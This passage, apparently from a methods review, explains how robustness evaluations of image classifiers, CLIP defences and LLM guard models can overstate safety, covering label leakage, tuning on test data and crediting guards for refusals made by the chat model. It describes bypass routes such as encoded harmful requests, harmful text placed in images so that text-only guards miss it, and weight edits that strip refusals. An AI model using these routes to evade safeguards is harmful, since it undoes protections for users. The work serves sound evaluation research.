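Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences whose original evaluations had all overstated robustness. Eleven of the evaluations failed. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of those 11 defences, but nobody had independently broken the other two. For one of the two, by Sarkar and colleagues, the attack scored 0.04 on the test, meaning it found a planted example only 4% of the time. The code had left the batch normalisation statistics unfrozen, so the model kept changing while the attack ran. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and increased PGD from 20 steps to 75, the attack scored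 1.0 on the test and cut the defence's accuracy from 60.15% to around 1%.

The other defense was a detector, and its test has two versions. In the regular version, the attack has to find a planted example that the detector accepts. In the inverted version, it has to find one that the detector flags. An attack that doesn't account for the detector may pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63. A new attack that accounted for the detector scored 0.99 and reduced the claimed 99% accuracy to below 12%.

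The evaluator can make the test harder by adding more class 0 copies, or easier by planting more class 1 copies. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with a hard version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. Any attack can pass a test that is easy enough, so the evaluator also needs the random search in step 5. A pass means nothing if random changes succeed just as often. One flawed evaluation passed because the test was too easy. Random changes alone succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers couldn't make the test harder.

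The other flawed evaluation that passed used a working attack incorrectly. The attack moved images away from the model's predicted label instead of the true one, so on images the model already got wrong, it sometimes corrected the mistake. The binarization test can't detect this flaw because its two-class model always classifies the starting image correctly, so the predicted and true labels are the same.

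A failed test also does not mean that the defence is sound or that the attack is useless. Four of the stronger attacks that broke these defences also failed the test, which suggests that even better attacks exist. A low score is therefore a reason to distrust a high robust accuracy, and a high score is only one of several requirements for trusting it.

### An attack that broke the rules

*Ensemble everything everywhere* is a 2024 defence that makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and classifies them using many of the network's layers. A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' votes and is meant to stop any one layer or class from dominating. With the public code, the defended models kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues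 (2024) ran a version of the binarization test on the original evaluation, and the attack passed only 60% of the time.

They then built a stronger attack in stages. The accuracies below are for 100 test images with a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Built on a copy that averages the votes instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
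| With EoT added | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Removing CrossMax while building the attack caused the largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the second largest on CIFAR-100. The copy without CrossMax has the same weights as the defended model, and images that fooled the copy fooled the defended model much more often than images from a direct attack did. If CrossMax had been making the model robust, those images should have failed. Averaging over more draws also helped the attack, but in a separate experiment the benefit levelled off at about 100 draws.

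These are corrected figures. In the first version of the study, the attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured its changes from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. Each stage could therefore use the full budget again, and the final changes were up to ten times larger than the defence's stated limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the bug. The defence still lost most of its claimed robustness after the correction, but the first version's evidence for that conclusion was invalid.

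A bug like this one makes a defence look worse than it is, which is the opposite of what a failed attack does. Measured accuracy is an upper limit on robust accuracy only if every attacked image stays within the budget and the evaluator scores it on the right model. Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked images to disk and use a separate program to score them against the original defence and data. That program doesn't depend on how the attack produced the images, so it can check the size of every change independently. Anyone can run the same check on the saved files.

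## How can the true label or the test attack leak into the defended model's score?

A defended model's score can be too high even when the attack stays within its budget and runs on the right model. PGD uses the true label to decide how to change an image, so the altered image can carry information about that label. In label leakage, the defence recovers this information and uses it to classify the image correctly. Developers can also inflate the score by tuning a defence on the same data and attacks that they later use to evaluate it.

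### Label leaking in adversarial training

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, noticed the effect after adversarially training an Inception v3 classifier on ImageNet. They used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step away from the true label, to make the attacked images for both training and testing. The trained network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and up to 88.7% of attacked ones.

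"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" suggests that the defended network had learned to recognise the attack. A single-step attack changes an image in a simple and predictable way that depends on the true label, so a network trained on many such images can infer the label from the change. The paper counts a label as leaked if the network classifies an image correctly when the attack used the true label, but misclassifies the same image when the attack didn't use it.

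To prevent this, they keep the true label out of the attack. The attack can instead move the input away from the label the network predicts, or towards the label it considers least likely. Here is the network's accuracy when they trained and tested it with the original attack, and then with the least-likely version.

| Attack used in training and testing | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
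|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Towards the least likely label | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The second row is still a poor guide to robustness, though it looks much more plausible. Removing the leak left a score of over 70%, but that score depended on a weak attack. When Kurakin and colleagues ran the least-likely attack for several steps instead of one, a network trained in the same way kept 29.1% accuracy at 2/255 and only 1.5% at 16/255.

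A score can also look normal when there is a leak. "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" reports that the adversarially trained digit classifier Goodfellow and colleagues described in 2014 leaked the labels of 79 out of 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed, because the attack caused many more errors than the leak corrected.

According to Kurakin and colleagues, the effect vanishes with attacks that take many steps, presumably because their output is more varied and harder to recognise. But Malik and colleagues found label leakage under PGD, a many-step attack, in defences that don't train on attacked images.

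### Correcting an image with noise

The leak comes from the way these defences correct an image. Tong, Lai and colleagues (2025) observed in *On the Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* that adding random noise to images greatly improves CLIP's performance. AOM, the defence they built on this observation, uses the same kind of correction as ReACT-CLIP. It moves an image's representation towards the average representation of several noisy copies, called the anchor, and a little past it.

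With v(x) for CLIP's representation of an image x, M for the number of noisy copies and ηᵢ for random Gaussian noise, the anchor a(x) and the corrected representation ṽ(x) are

$$a(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}v(x+\sigma\eta_i),\qquad \tilde v(x)=v(x)+\alpha\,\big[a(x)-v(x)\big]$$

σ sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how far the representation moves. The representation is unchanged at α = 0, moves to the anchor at α = 1, and continues past it in the same direction when α is greater than 1.

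AOM corrects every image, with σ = 0.1 and α = 1.2. DefendCLIP, which Brahma and Biswas (2026) proposed in *Defending CLIP via Noise-Induced Feature Dynamics for Training-Free, Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness*, uses the same two values but adds a gate. ReACT-CLIP raises α to 2 and chooses σ separately for each image. It bases that choice on the gate's first measurement, r, which compares how far the representation moves under weak noise (d_low, with σ = 0.02) and under stronger noise (d_high, with σ = 0.05):

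$$r(x)=\frac{d_{\text{high}}(x)-d_{\text{low}}(x)}{d_{\text{low}}(x)},\qquad \sigma(x)=0.03+0.042\,r(x)$$

Weak noise often barely moves the representation of a strongly attacked image, while stronger noise moves it a lot. So r tends to grow with attack strength, and strongly attacked images get a larger correction.

### How the correction turns wrong answers into right ones

Suppose CLIP mistakes an unattacked photograph of a cat for a dog, and the evaluator then attacks every test image, including this one.

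1. PGD takes the true label, "cat", and moves the image's representation even further away from "cat". CLIP was already wrong, so its answer needn't change.
2. The defence adds noise. This disrupts some of the attack's carefully chosen changes, so the anchor lies back in the direction of "cat".
3. The correction moves the representation in that direction and past the anchor, possibly past the point where the clean image started.
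4. The defended system answers "cat", and the evaluator counts a successful defence.

Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. Let the clean image have a score of −1, where anything above zero means that "cat" wins. The attack lowers the score to −11. Noise undoes seven points of the damage, so the anchor is at −4. With α = 2, the correction moves the score by twice those seven points, to −11 + 14 = 3, and the answer becomes "cat". With α = 1.2, the score only reaches −2.6 and the answer stays wrong. If nobody had attacked the image, the anchor would have been close to −1 and the correction would have had almost nothing to amplify. (Real representations have hundreds of dimensions, so the correction rarely retraces the attack this neatly.)

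Let x′ᵢ be the attacked version of test image xᵢ. The score from attacking all n images then has two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[g(x'_i)=y_i]=\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,f(x_i)=y_i}\mathbf 1[g(x'_i)=y_i]}_{\text{true robustness}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,f(x_i)\ne y_i}\mathbf 1[g(x'_i)=y_i]}_{\text{label leakage}}$$

The names come from Malik and colleagues. "True robustness" is a generous name, since the first part only counts images that plain CLIP still classified correctly when attacked.

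The second part could include genuine improvements, because a defence might correct some of CLIP's ordinary mistakes. To check this, they took the images that CLIP gets wrong and ran them through DefendCLIP's correction without attacking them first. Almost none became right, but tens of thousands did when they attacked the same images before correcting them. The correction must therefore have used information that the attack supplied. This check is only valid if the correction actually ran, since a closed gate would have returned CLIP's wrong answer. They describe passing the images "directly through the correction operator", which suggests that the gate wasn't involved.

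### How much the leak adds

Malik and colleagues measured leakage on twelve datasets with more than 140,000 test images in total. Plain CLIP misclassifies roughly a third of them, and at worst the attack and correction together turned about two-thirds of those errors, or around 30,000 images, into right answers.

The effect of leakage on the score depends heavily on the settings. The first row below gives the highest accuracy they obtained with a strong correction (α = 2.4) when they attacked every image. Plain CLIP's accuracy on clean images is 66.5%. The second row shows how much leakage adds to DefendCLIP's accuracy at its published settings.

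| | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy with leakage, α = 2.4 | 73.5% | 81.9% | 80.6% | 85.3% |
| Inflation at DefendCLIP's published settings | 3.7 points | 4.5 points | 2.3 points | 0.5 points |

Neither AOM nor DefendCLIP used a correction as strong as the one behind the 85.3%. For DefendCLIP as published, the leak adds a few points but doesn't explain most of the score. The leak matters most around the 4/255 budget, which Brahma and Biswas used for tests on 15 datasets. Malik and colleagues say that neither they nor Tong and colleagues corrected for leakage in their own results.

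The leak is also worse on datasets where CLIP is less accurate, because the correction has more wrong answers to change. A defence could therefore appear to help most on the tasks where the base model is weakest.

Leakage can mislead developers as well as readers. When Malik and colleagues attacked every image, measured accuracy kept rising as they increased α, and it passed plain CLIP's clean accuracy at an α of about 1.4 or 1.5. A developer who tuned the defence on this score would always pick the strongest correction available. ReACT-CLIP uses an α of 2, well within the range where leakage is large, so its developers would probably have reported better numbers if they had ignored leakage.

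They solve this by attacking only the images that plain CLIP classifies correctly and passing the other images to the defence unaltered. They rescored every defence in their comparison this way.

The 2016 remedy of replacing the true label with the predicted one would work less well here. If CLIP classifies the cat as a dog, an attack on the predicted label may correct the mistake, as happened in one of the flawed evaluations that Zimmermann and colleagues examined. An attack towards the least likely label avoids this problem, unless that label is the true one.

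### Two limits that any robust accuracy must obey

Two simple rules can expose a leaky score without any new experiments. An attacker can always leave an image alone, so a model's robust accuracy can't be higher than its clean accuracy. Nor can it rise with the budget, as ReACT-CLIP's scores under PGD-100 did. For any two budgets with 0 ≤ ε₁ ≤ ε₂,

$$\text{robust accuracy}(g,\epsilon_2)\;\le\;\text{robust accuracy}(g,\epsilon_1)\;\le\;\text{clean accuracy}(g)$$

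A measured score that breaks either rule is too high to be the robust accuracy.

Kurakin and colleagues used the first rule in 2016. They divided accuracy on attacked images by accuracy on clean ones and said a successful attack should never give a ratio above 1.

The rule must use the clean accuracy of g, the defended model. Malik and colleagues instead use plain CLIP's 66.5% as the ceiling, which can be too low or too high. A defence sometimes beats the base model on clean images. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, the defence TTC gets 53.13% of clean images right, against 42.59% for plain CLIP, so TTC's score could exceed CLIP's ceiling without any leak. Other defences do worse than plain CLIP on clean images, so their scores can be impossibly high and still be below 66.5%.

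In the runs that Malik and colleagues rescored to remove the leakage, a defence could earn credit only for images that CLIP had classified correctly, which make up 66.5% of the total. This scoring guaranteed that no setting would exceed 66.5%, but they take that result as a sign that the requirement holds again.

### What remains after the correction

These are some of the main results under the corrected scoring, averaged over the twelve datasets. All attacks are PGD-10, built on plain CLIP. MAC is a defence that changes the incoming image to counteract a possible attack.

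| System | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 66.52% | 3.40% | 0.07% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| AOM | 50.60% | 55.86% | 49.62% | 30.83% | 13.33% |
| MAC | 66.14% | 23.72% | 33.29% | 18.98% | 8.75% |
| DefendCLIP | 62.70% | 47.42% | 46.85% | 28.14% | 10.64% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.38% | 58.47% | 61.04% | 59.92% | 59.83% |

ReACT-CLIP has the highest score at every budget. Its lead over AOM, the next best, grows from 2.61 points at 1/255 to 46.50 points at 16/255.

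Three of the four defences still gain accuracy when the attack is allowed a larger perturbation, which is impossible for robust accuracy. AOM is more accurate at 1/255 than on clean images. Between 1/255 and 4/255, MAC gains almost ten points and ReACT-CLIP gains 2.57.

#### AOM

AOM's accuracy under attack at 1/255 is higher than its clean accuracy on each of the twelve datasets. The gap is largest on CIFAR-10, where AOM gets 55.10% of images right in the clean test and 72.66% in the attacked test. Under the corrected scoring, the two tests differ only in images that plain CLIP got right. So AOM misclassifies at least 17.56% of the CIFAR-10 images when they are clean but classifies them correctly after an attack.

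The same mechanism seems to affect a different group of images. The correction damages many clean images because they contain no attack to reverse. When an image has been attacked, the correction can reverse the attack's direction, which leads back to the true label. The new scoring removes label leakage as Malik and colleagues define it, but their definition covers only the images that the base model got wrong. Some leakage probably remains under the older definition, which counts any case where the model is right only because the attack used the true label.

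*FPT-Noise* (2025), which proposes another defence for CLIP, reports that AOM lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 3% to 4%. In Malik and colleagues' rerun, the loss is about 30 points. They reproduced AOM by running DefendCLIP's code with the gate switched off, so their version may differ from the original. The rerun's clean and attacked scores presumably come from the same code, so the rerun still breaks the rule, but the original AOM might not.

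#### ReACT-CLIP

ReACT-CLIP's accuracy is higher at 4/255 than at 1/255 on all twelve datasets except Food101. On EuroSAT, the increase is larger than average, from 25.95% at 1/255 to 36.75% at 4/255 and 40.54% at 16/255.

Malik and colleagues' data fit their explanation that the gate misses some weakly attacked images. When they set the threshold at 0.9, so that the gate opened less often, accuracy rose by 5.31 points between 1/255 and 4/255, compared with only 1.67 points at a threshold of 0.6.

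On the nine datasets where Malik and colleagues also ran PGD-100, ReACT-CLIP's accuracy at 16/255 rises from an average of 58.8% under PGD-10 to 64.25% under PGD-100. The gate can't explain this increase, because at this budget it had already opened for every attacked image in the PGD-10 test. The extra steps probably helped the correction itself. Malik and colleagues found that r is larger after PGD-100, which means that a more thorough attack on plain CLIP leads to a stronger correction.

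The paper presents PGD-100 as a check that the gains don't depend on a weak attack. The test does show that the defence works on images that fool plain CLIP more thoroughly, but the attack that was stronger against f was weaker against g here.

ReACT-CLIP's accuracy under PGD-100 is also slightly higher than its clean accuracy on six of the nine datasets. On five of them the difference is 0.22 points or less, which could come from the defence's random noise. On CIFAR-100 it is 0.77 points, or 77 images in 10,000, which is harder to explain that way. AOM's accuracy under PGD-100 at 4/255 is 61.07%, much higher than its clean accuracy of 51.86% on the same datasets.

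### What the rules can and can't repair

An evaluator can enforce both rules when counting the results. The defended model gets credit for an image at a given budget only if it is right about the clean image and about the attacked versions at every smaller budget tested. If x′ᵢ(e) is the version of image i attacked with budget e, and x′ᵢ(0) is the clean image, the score becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{e\in\{0,\dots,\epsilon\}}\mathbf 1\big[g(x'_i(e))=y_i\big]$$

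where the minimum runs over the budgets that the evaluator tested. This is the per-input counting that Carlini and colleagues recommend, with the clean image and the smaller budgets included among the attacks. It removes the leaked answers, because the defended model was wrong about those images before the attack. It also lets a defence keep the credit for an image that f gets wrong and g gets right, provided that g stays right under attack. For this the evaluator has to attack every image that g classifies correctly, including those that f got wrong.

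The published averages aren't enough to make this count, but they give an upper limit. ReACT-CLIP's robust accuracy at 16/255 can't exceed its lowest score at any budget up to 16/255. Averaging the lowest score on each dataset gives a limit of about 57.7%, below the reported 59.83%.

That is a small change, and 57.7% is not a reliable estimate of robustness. The limit comes entirely from attacks on plain CLIP, and a score can satisfy both rules and still be far too high. DefendCLIP's averages satisfy both, even though they come from the same oblivious attack.

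A rise in accuracy at a larger perturbation size doesn't identify its cause either. In the 2016 experiments, a network trained with the least-likely attack scored 72.9% at 2/255 and 76.2% at 8/255 when Kurakin and colleagues tested it with an attack that used the true label. They attributed this kind of rise to label leaking. But accuracy also rose slightly, from 72.8% to 73.4%, when neither training nor testing used the true label. An attack that always takes a single step of the full permitted size may lower accuracy less when that step is larger.

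### Tuning the defence on the test

Malik and colleagues calibrated the two numbers in ReACT-CLIP's formula for σ, 0.03 and 0.042, on the Caltech256 dataset. They attacked its images with PGD-10 at 1/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. For each budget, they recorded the average r and searched for the noise strength that gave the defended model the highest accuracy. They then fitted a straight line to the four points and used it unchanged in all their tests.

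Caltech256 is also one of the twelve datasets in the main test, which uses the same attack and the same four budgets. Its test set has 30,607 images, which appears to be the whole dataset, so the calibration images were almost certainly test images too. This is tuning leakage, because the developers chose settings that worked well on part of the test. The defence may therefore score better on that part than it would on new data.

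The leak through the dataset seems to have little effect on the score, because fitting two numbers to four points leaves little room for memorising images. Without Caltech256, ReACT-CLIP averages 58.4% at 16/255 in the main results and AOM 13.0%, so the lead shrinks from 46.5 to about 45.4 points.

The other attacks are a better test, because Malik and colleagues ran them on nine datasets that don't include Caltech256. C&W-10 is a ten-step attack based on Carlini and Wagner's work. The table gives ReACT-CLIP's accuracy and, in brackets, its lead over the best other test-time defence.

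| Attack | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-100 | 58.99% (+0.89) | 63.67% (+2.60) | 63.37% (+16.64) | 64.25% (+46.02) |
| C&W-10 | 56.40% (−0.37) | 59.69% (+7.46) | 57.29% (+26.42) | 57.19% (+40.77) |
| AutoAttack | 57.85% (+1.44) | 60.84% (+8.37) | 58.89% (+27.16) | 58.96% (+41.82) |

The large leads at 8/255 and 16/255 therefore don't depend on Caltech256 or on PGD-10. On ImageNet and four variants of it, ReACT-CLIP's accuracy under PGD-10 stays between 41.34% and 42.97%, and it leads by 31.46 points at 16/255. On the original twelve datasets, its accuracy is 58.64% at 24/255 and 58.89% at 32/255, budgets that weren't part of the calibration. At 1/255, however, its lead is at most 1.44 points in the additional tests on the nine datasets and ImageNet, and AOM is slightly ahead under C&W-10.

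Besides the calibration, ReACT-CLIP's developers tuned the gate's threshold, the number of noisy copies and α, and justified the values they adopted with average results on the twelve test datasets. The threshold mattered mainly for weak attacks. Between thresholds of 0.6 and 0.9, accuracy ranged from 59.62% to 55.27% at 1/255, but changed by less than a percentage point at 4/255 and above. α mattered much more. With α = 1.2, accuracy at 16/255 was 40.2%, roughly 20 points below the accuracy at the adopted setting. But accuracy levelled off at around α = 2, so a developer using other data would probably have chosen a similar value and got a similar score.

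The comparison with older defences is somewhat uneven, because ReACT-CLIP's calibration covered all four test budgets while each older defence used a single recommended configuration. DefendCLIP was never tuned for 16/255, which partly explains its collapse there. But ReACT-CLIP still leads it by about 14 points at 4/255, which is within the range DefendCLIP was tuned for.

The attack is the more serious concern. Kurakin and colleagues noticed that a network trained on attacks of one fixed size became robust only to that size, so they varied the size at random during training. ReACT-CLIP's developers also covered several sizes, but the images in the calibration and in every test came from attacks on plain CLIP. The line that sets σ relies on the assumption that a badly damaged representation has a large r, because that was true of those images. An attacker who knows about the defence could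 look for images that fool CLIP badly but keep r small, so that σ stays small and the correction is too weak. None of the extra datasets, budgets or attack methods tests that assumption.

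## How much of the measured safety belongs to the defence?

When a chat model has a guard in front of it, either one can refuse a harmful request. The guard is a separate classifier that checks each request first. If it blocks the request, the system returns a fixed refusal message without running the chat model. If it lets the request through, the chat model can still refuse, because its developers trained it to. An evaluation that reports only the total number of refusals may therefore credit the guard with refusals that came from the chat model.

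### Counting the two kinds of refusal

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two. A block replaces the chat model's answer, so no response can count as both a block and a refusal by the model. They counted blocks by searching for the guard's exact message, then had another language model judge which of the remaining answers were refusals. An evaluator can do this with saved responses, without running the guard or the chat model again. With B for the number of blocks and M for the number of refusals by the model,

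$$\text{guard's share of refusals}=\frac{B}{B+M}$$

WildGuard, a guard that accepts only text, was placed in front of InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, which accept both text and images. Each run used 100 harmful requests. In some runs the requests were encoded, meaning rewritten to make them harder for a filter to recognise.

| What the guard received | Blocks | Model's refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
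| A neutral sentence, with the harmful request in an image | 0 | 36 or 91 | 0% |
| The encoded request, as the attacker sent it | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
| The plain request behind the encoded one | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The guard, models, set of requests and judge were the same throughout. The requests in the images weren't encoded, but encoding them wouldn't have changed the zero, because the guard would still have received only the neutral sentence. Between the second and third rows, attack success falls from 25–48% to 1%. A reader who saw only those rates would probably conclude the guard had become better at detecting attacks.

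Zhang and colleagues devised this analysis after collecting the data, so they wrote down predictions and then tested them on 20 new combinations of guard, model and attack. The predictions held. When they repeated the encoded runs, WildGuard again blocked 28 to 30 requests. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of 18 guard models, also found that encoded prompts degraded their performance more than any other kind of attack it tested.

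They attribute less than half of the measured safety in the second row to the guard, but that depends on what counts as a refusal. Under one encoding, InternVL3 gave 34 refusals, but a second judge also rated 13 of those answers harmful because the model had refused and then partly complied. If those 13 don't count as refusals, the guard's share rises from 45% to 57%. Under the same encoding, the guard's share for Pixtral also rises above half. Under the other encoding, it stays below half for both models.

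### A guard that never receives the image

To study the 0% case, Zhang and colleagues sent each harmful request once as text and once as a picture of the same text. They tested a third model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with three guards.

| Guard | Accepts images? | Blocked as text | Blocked as image |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | No | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Llama Guard 3 | No | 81 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Yes | 99 of 100 | 99 of 100 |

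The software removes the image before calling the text-only guards, so they received the same neutral sentence for all 300 requests sent as images. They blocked none of the 100 harmful requests, none of the 100 ordinary harmless ones, and none of the 100 harmless ones chosen because they look suspicious. These zeros therefore don't measure how accurately the guards judge content.

When the requests came as text, WildGuard's block rate was 87 percentage points higher for harmful requests than for ordinary harmless ones, and Llama Guard's was 80 points higher. With images, the difference was zero for both, and improving either classifier could not change that as long as the software doesn't pass it the image.

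When the guard passes every request, the defended system is identical to the base model, so their scores should match apart from noise. Attack success on Pixtral was 60% with no guard and 59% and 61% with the two text-only guards. The refusal counts for InternVL3 agree less well. The model refused 91 of the 100 image requests behind either text-only guard, but Zhang and colleagues report 75 refusals with no guard. A guard that passed everything can't have added 16 refusals, so the difference presumably comes from variation between runs or from how the refusals were counted.

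Two systems can refuse nearly the same number of requests even when the guard in one of them contributes nothing. On InternVL3, the system with GuardReasoner-VL refused all 100 image requests, and the guard produced 99 of those refusals. The system with a text-only guard refused 91, but all of those refusals came from InternVL3 itself. A developer who kept the text-only guard and replaced InternVL3 with Pixtral would lose many of these refusals, because Pixtral answers most of the requests. On Pixtral, GuardReasoner-VL cut attack success on images from 60% to 2%.

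### Giving the defence the plain request

In the 99% case, the evaluator gave the guard a privileged input, which is information that a deployed guard wouldn't have. The chat model received the encoded request, but the guard received the plain request that the attacker had tried to hide. Label leakage also gives the defence information about the right answer, but that information enters the input through the attack rather than directly from the evaluator.

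Zhang and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in their tests of ECSO, a defence for models that accept images. ECSO works in up to four steps, all using the same chat model.

1. The model answers the request as usual.
2. If there is an image, ECSO shows the model the request and its answer, and asks whether the answer is harmful.
3. If the model says yes, ECSO asks it to describe the image in light of the request.
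4. The model answers the request again from that description, without the image and with an instruction to be harmless.

The last three steps each insert the request into a new prompt, so the evaluator has to choose which version of it to use. The attacks were in the text, and ECSO does nothing without an image, so the researchers attached an unrelated image to activate it. They then compared attack success with and without the image.

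With the plain request inserted, attack success on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 68% to 5%, a benefit of 63 points. With the encoded request, the benefit was only 3 points and not statistically significant. These results came from different days, so the researchers later collected data for both conditions together. The benefit with the encoded request was then 11 points, still not significant. The exact figure of 3 is therefore unreliable, but most of the original benefit seems to have come from the privileged input, the plain request.

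In six of the seven combinations of model and encoding tested this way, the privileged input added between 18 and 60 points to the measured benefit. In the seventh, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, ECSO did about as well without that input (27 points) as with it (24 points).

Carlini and colleagues' rule about secrets limits what an evaluator may hide from the attacker, but it doesn't cover what the evaluator may give the defence. If the evaluator gives a guard the plain request, an adaptive attack might not expose the problem, because the guard can recognise the request however well the attacker disguises it.

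### Why it matters where the defence reads

A privileged input can help only if it affects the system's final output. Zhang and colleagues compared WildGuard and ECSO with SemanticSmooth, which rewrites the prompt several times, has the model answer each version, and chooses one of the answers by majority vote. The table gives the reduction in attack success compared with no defence, across two models, InternVL3 and Pixtral, and two encodings.

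| Defence | What the privileged input can affect | Reduction with it | Reduction without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Whether to block the request | 38 to 59 points | 9 to 20 points |
| ECSO | The harm check, the description and the second answer | 8 to 38 points | −4 to 7 points |
| SemanticSmooth | Which finished answer to return | 2 to 57 points | 4 to 58 points |

WildGuard still helps without the privileged input, but only a sixth to a third as much. None of ECSO's four results without that input is statistically significant. The input makes almost no difference to SemanticSmooth's results, which are very good against one encoding and weak against the other. In the runs that the researchers checked, the input changed at least 96% of the answers SemanticSmooth returned, so it did reach the defence. But SemanticSmooth had already produced all its candidate answers from the encoded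 prompt, so choosing a different one rarely turned a harmful answer into a harmless one.

These three defences differ in many ways, so the table alone can't show that the input's entry point is what matters. The researchers therefore gave ECSO the plain request in one step at a time. They had predicted that it would help most in the harm check, where ECSO decides whether to step in, but it made no significant difference there or in the image description. In the final step alone, the plain request cut attack success from 48% to 30% on InternVL3 and from 52% to 26% on Pixtral.

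That was with one of the two encodings. With the other, no single step had a significant effect, so the explanation rests on two cases. In those cases, the measured benefit came largely from removing the attack, because the evaluation had replaced the disguised request with an ordinary harmful one just before the model wrote its final answer. The model's safety training could then deal with the ordinary request, helped by ECSO's instruction to be harmless.

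Some defences can't have a privileged input of this kind. If a defence only adds safety instructions around the prompt, the chat model receives whatever text the defence receives, so inserting the plain request would be a different test.

When the researchers repeated the whole comparison, WildGuard again gained the most from the privileged input, and SemanticSmooth again gained nothing measurable. The sizes of the gains were less stable, and one of ECSO's fell from 23 points to 10. They draw conclusions only about the order of the three defences and warn against applying the numbers to other systems.

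### How released code supplies the privileged input

An evaluator can make this mistake even when following the published code. ECSO's reference implementation has a single field for the prompt and uses it in every step. That works when the benchmark's request and the user's prompt are the same text, but in an encoded attack they differ, and one field can't hold both. Someone who adapts the code for such a test may fill the later steps with the benchmark's plain request without noticing that they made a choice.

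Zhang and colleagues also read the code of four other defence projects and the data files of a widely used benchmark. The benchmark stores the plain request next to the text that the attacker sends, with nothing to show which is which. One defence's code keeps the plain request in an extra field but never uses it. Another defence checks only the model's output, so it has no prompt field that could hold the wrong text. A third keeps the two texts in separate fields and documents what each is for, as the researchers recommend.

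The audit found no published result that this error had inflated. The only confirmed case is the audit's own ECSO experiment, so it shows that the error is easy to make, but not that it is common.

### Who refused and what changed

Even without a privileged input, the guard's share of refusals doesn't measure how much harm the guard prevents. Suppose a chat model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests by itself and answers the other five. A developer adds a guard that blocks 90 requests, all of which the model would have refused anyway. The guard produces 90 of the system's 95 refusals, but the system still answers the same five harmful requests.

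Now suppose the model refuses 80 requests and answers 20, and the guard blocks only 10, all from those 20. The guard accounts for 10 of the 90 requests stopped, or 11%, but it halves the number of harmful answers, from 20 to 10.

To measure the causal effect, the evaluator has to run the same requests without the guard. For a guard that either blocks a request or passes it on unchanged, and a model that always gives the same answer to the same request, the effect on n harmful requests is

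$$\text{ASR}(f)-\text{ASR}(g)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[\text{guard blocks }x_i]\;\mathbf 1[f(x_i)\text{ is harmful}]$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. Only blocks on requests that f would have answered harmfully count. The share of refusals counts every block.

The two measures also diverge in Zhang and colleagues' data. Llama Guard blocked 81 of 100 plain text requests when placed in front of either model below.

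| Model behind Llama Guard | Guard's share of refusals | Attack success without guard | Attack success with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 84% | 5% | 5% |
| Pixtral-12B | 89% | 45% | 9% |

The shares are almost the same, but the guard prevented most of Pixtral's harmful answers and made no measurable difference to InternVL3, which already refused nearly all these requests without it.

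Many of a guard's blocks can be redundant. With one encoding, WildGuard blocked 28 of 100 encoded requests to InternVL3, and attack success fell from 57% to 48%, so only about nine of the blocks seem to have prevented a harmful answer. In a repeat of the experiment, WildGuard again blocked 28 requests, but attack success fell by 16 points. With 100 requests, the guard's causal effect on attack success is therefore much less certain than the number of blocks.

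By the formula above, a guard of this type can't increase attack success, apart from noise, but a defence that changes the prompt can. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested the same 300 attempts with no defence and with a safeguard called the perturbation aggregator. The aggregator stopped 43 attacks that had worked without it, but 15 others worked only when it was present, so the net benefit was 28 attempts, or about nine points. Five other safeguards left attack success within the margin of error of the undefended 74%, while a guard model cut it to 3%. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), every defence tested against single-message attacks raised attack success in at least one setting, and the largest effect in the study was an increase.

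The language model that grades the answers can also refuse. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the grader sometimes declined to judge a response, most often when the attack had succeeded. Counting those cases as safe would have lowered the measured attack success by 7 to 9 points for each defence affected, even though neither the defence nor the chat model had refused.

The same comparison is needed to measure a defence's side effects. With the unrelated picture attached, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 78% of harmless requests both with and without ECSO, compared with 11% when there was no picture. The extra refusals therefore shouldn't be attributed to ECSO.

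### Subtracting the damage that the attack does

An attack can damage a model in a way that looks like a successful defence. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) studies attackers who download a model and edit its weights to remove its refusals. It proposes a defence that trains the model to make serious errors in its answers to hazardous requests after such an edit. The training uses an adapter that is later merged into the model's weights. The paper scores the defence by the share of answers with a fatal flaw, an error that would make the described procedure fail.

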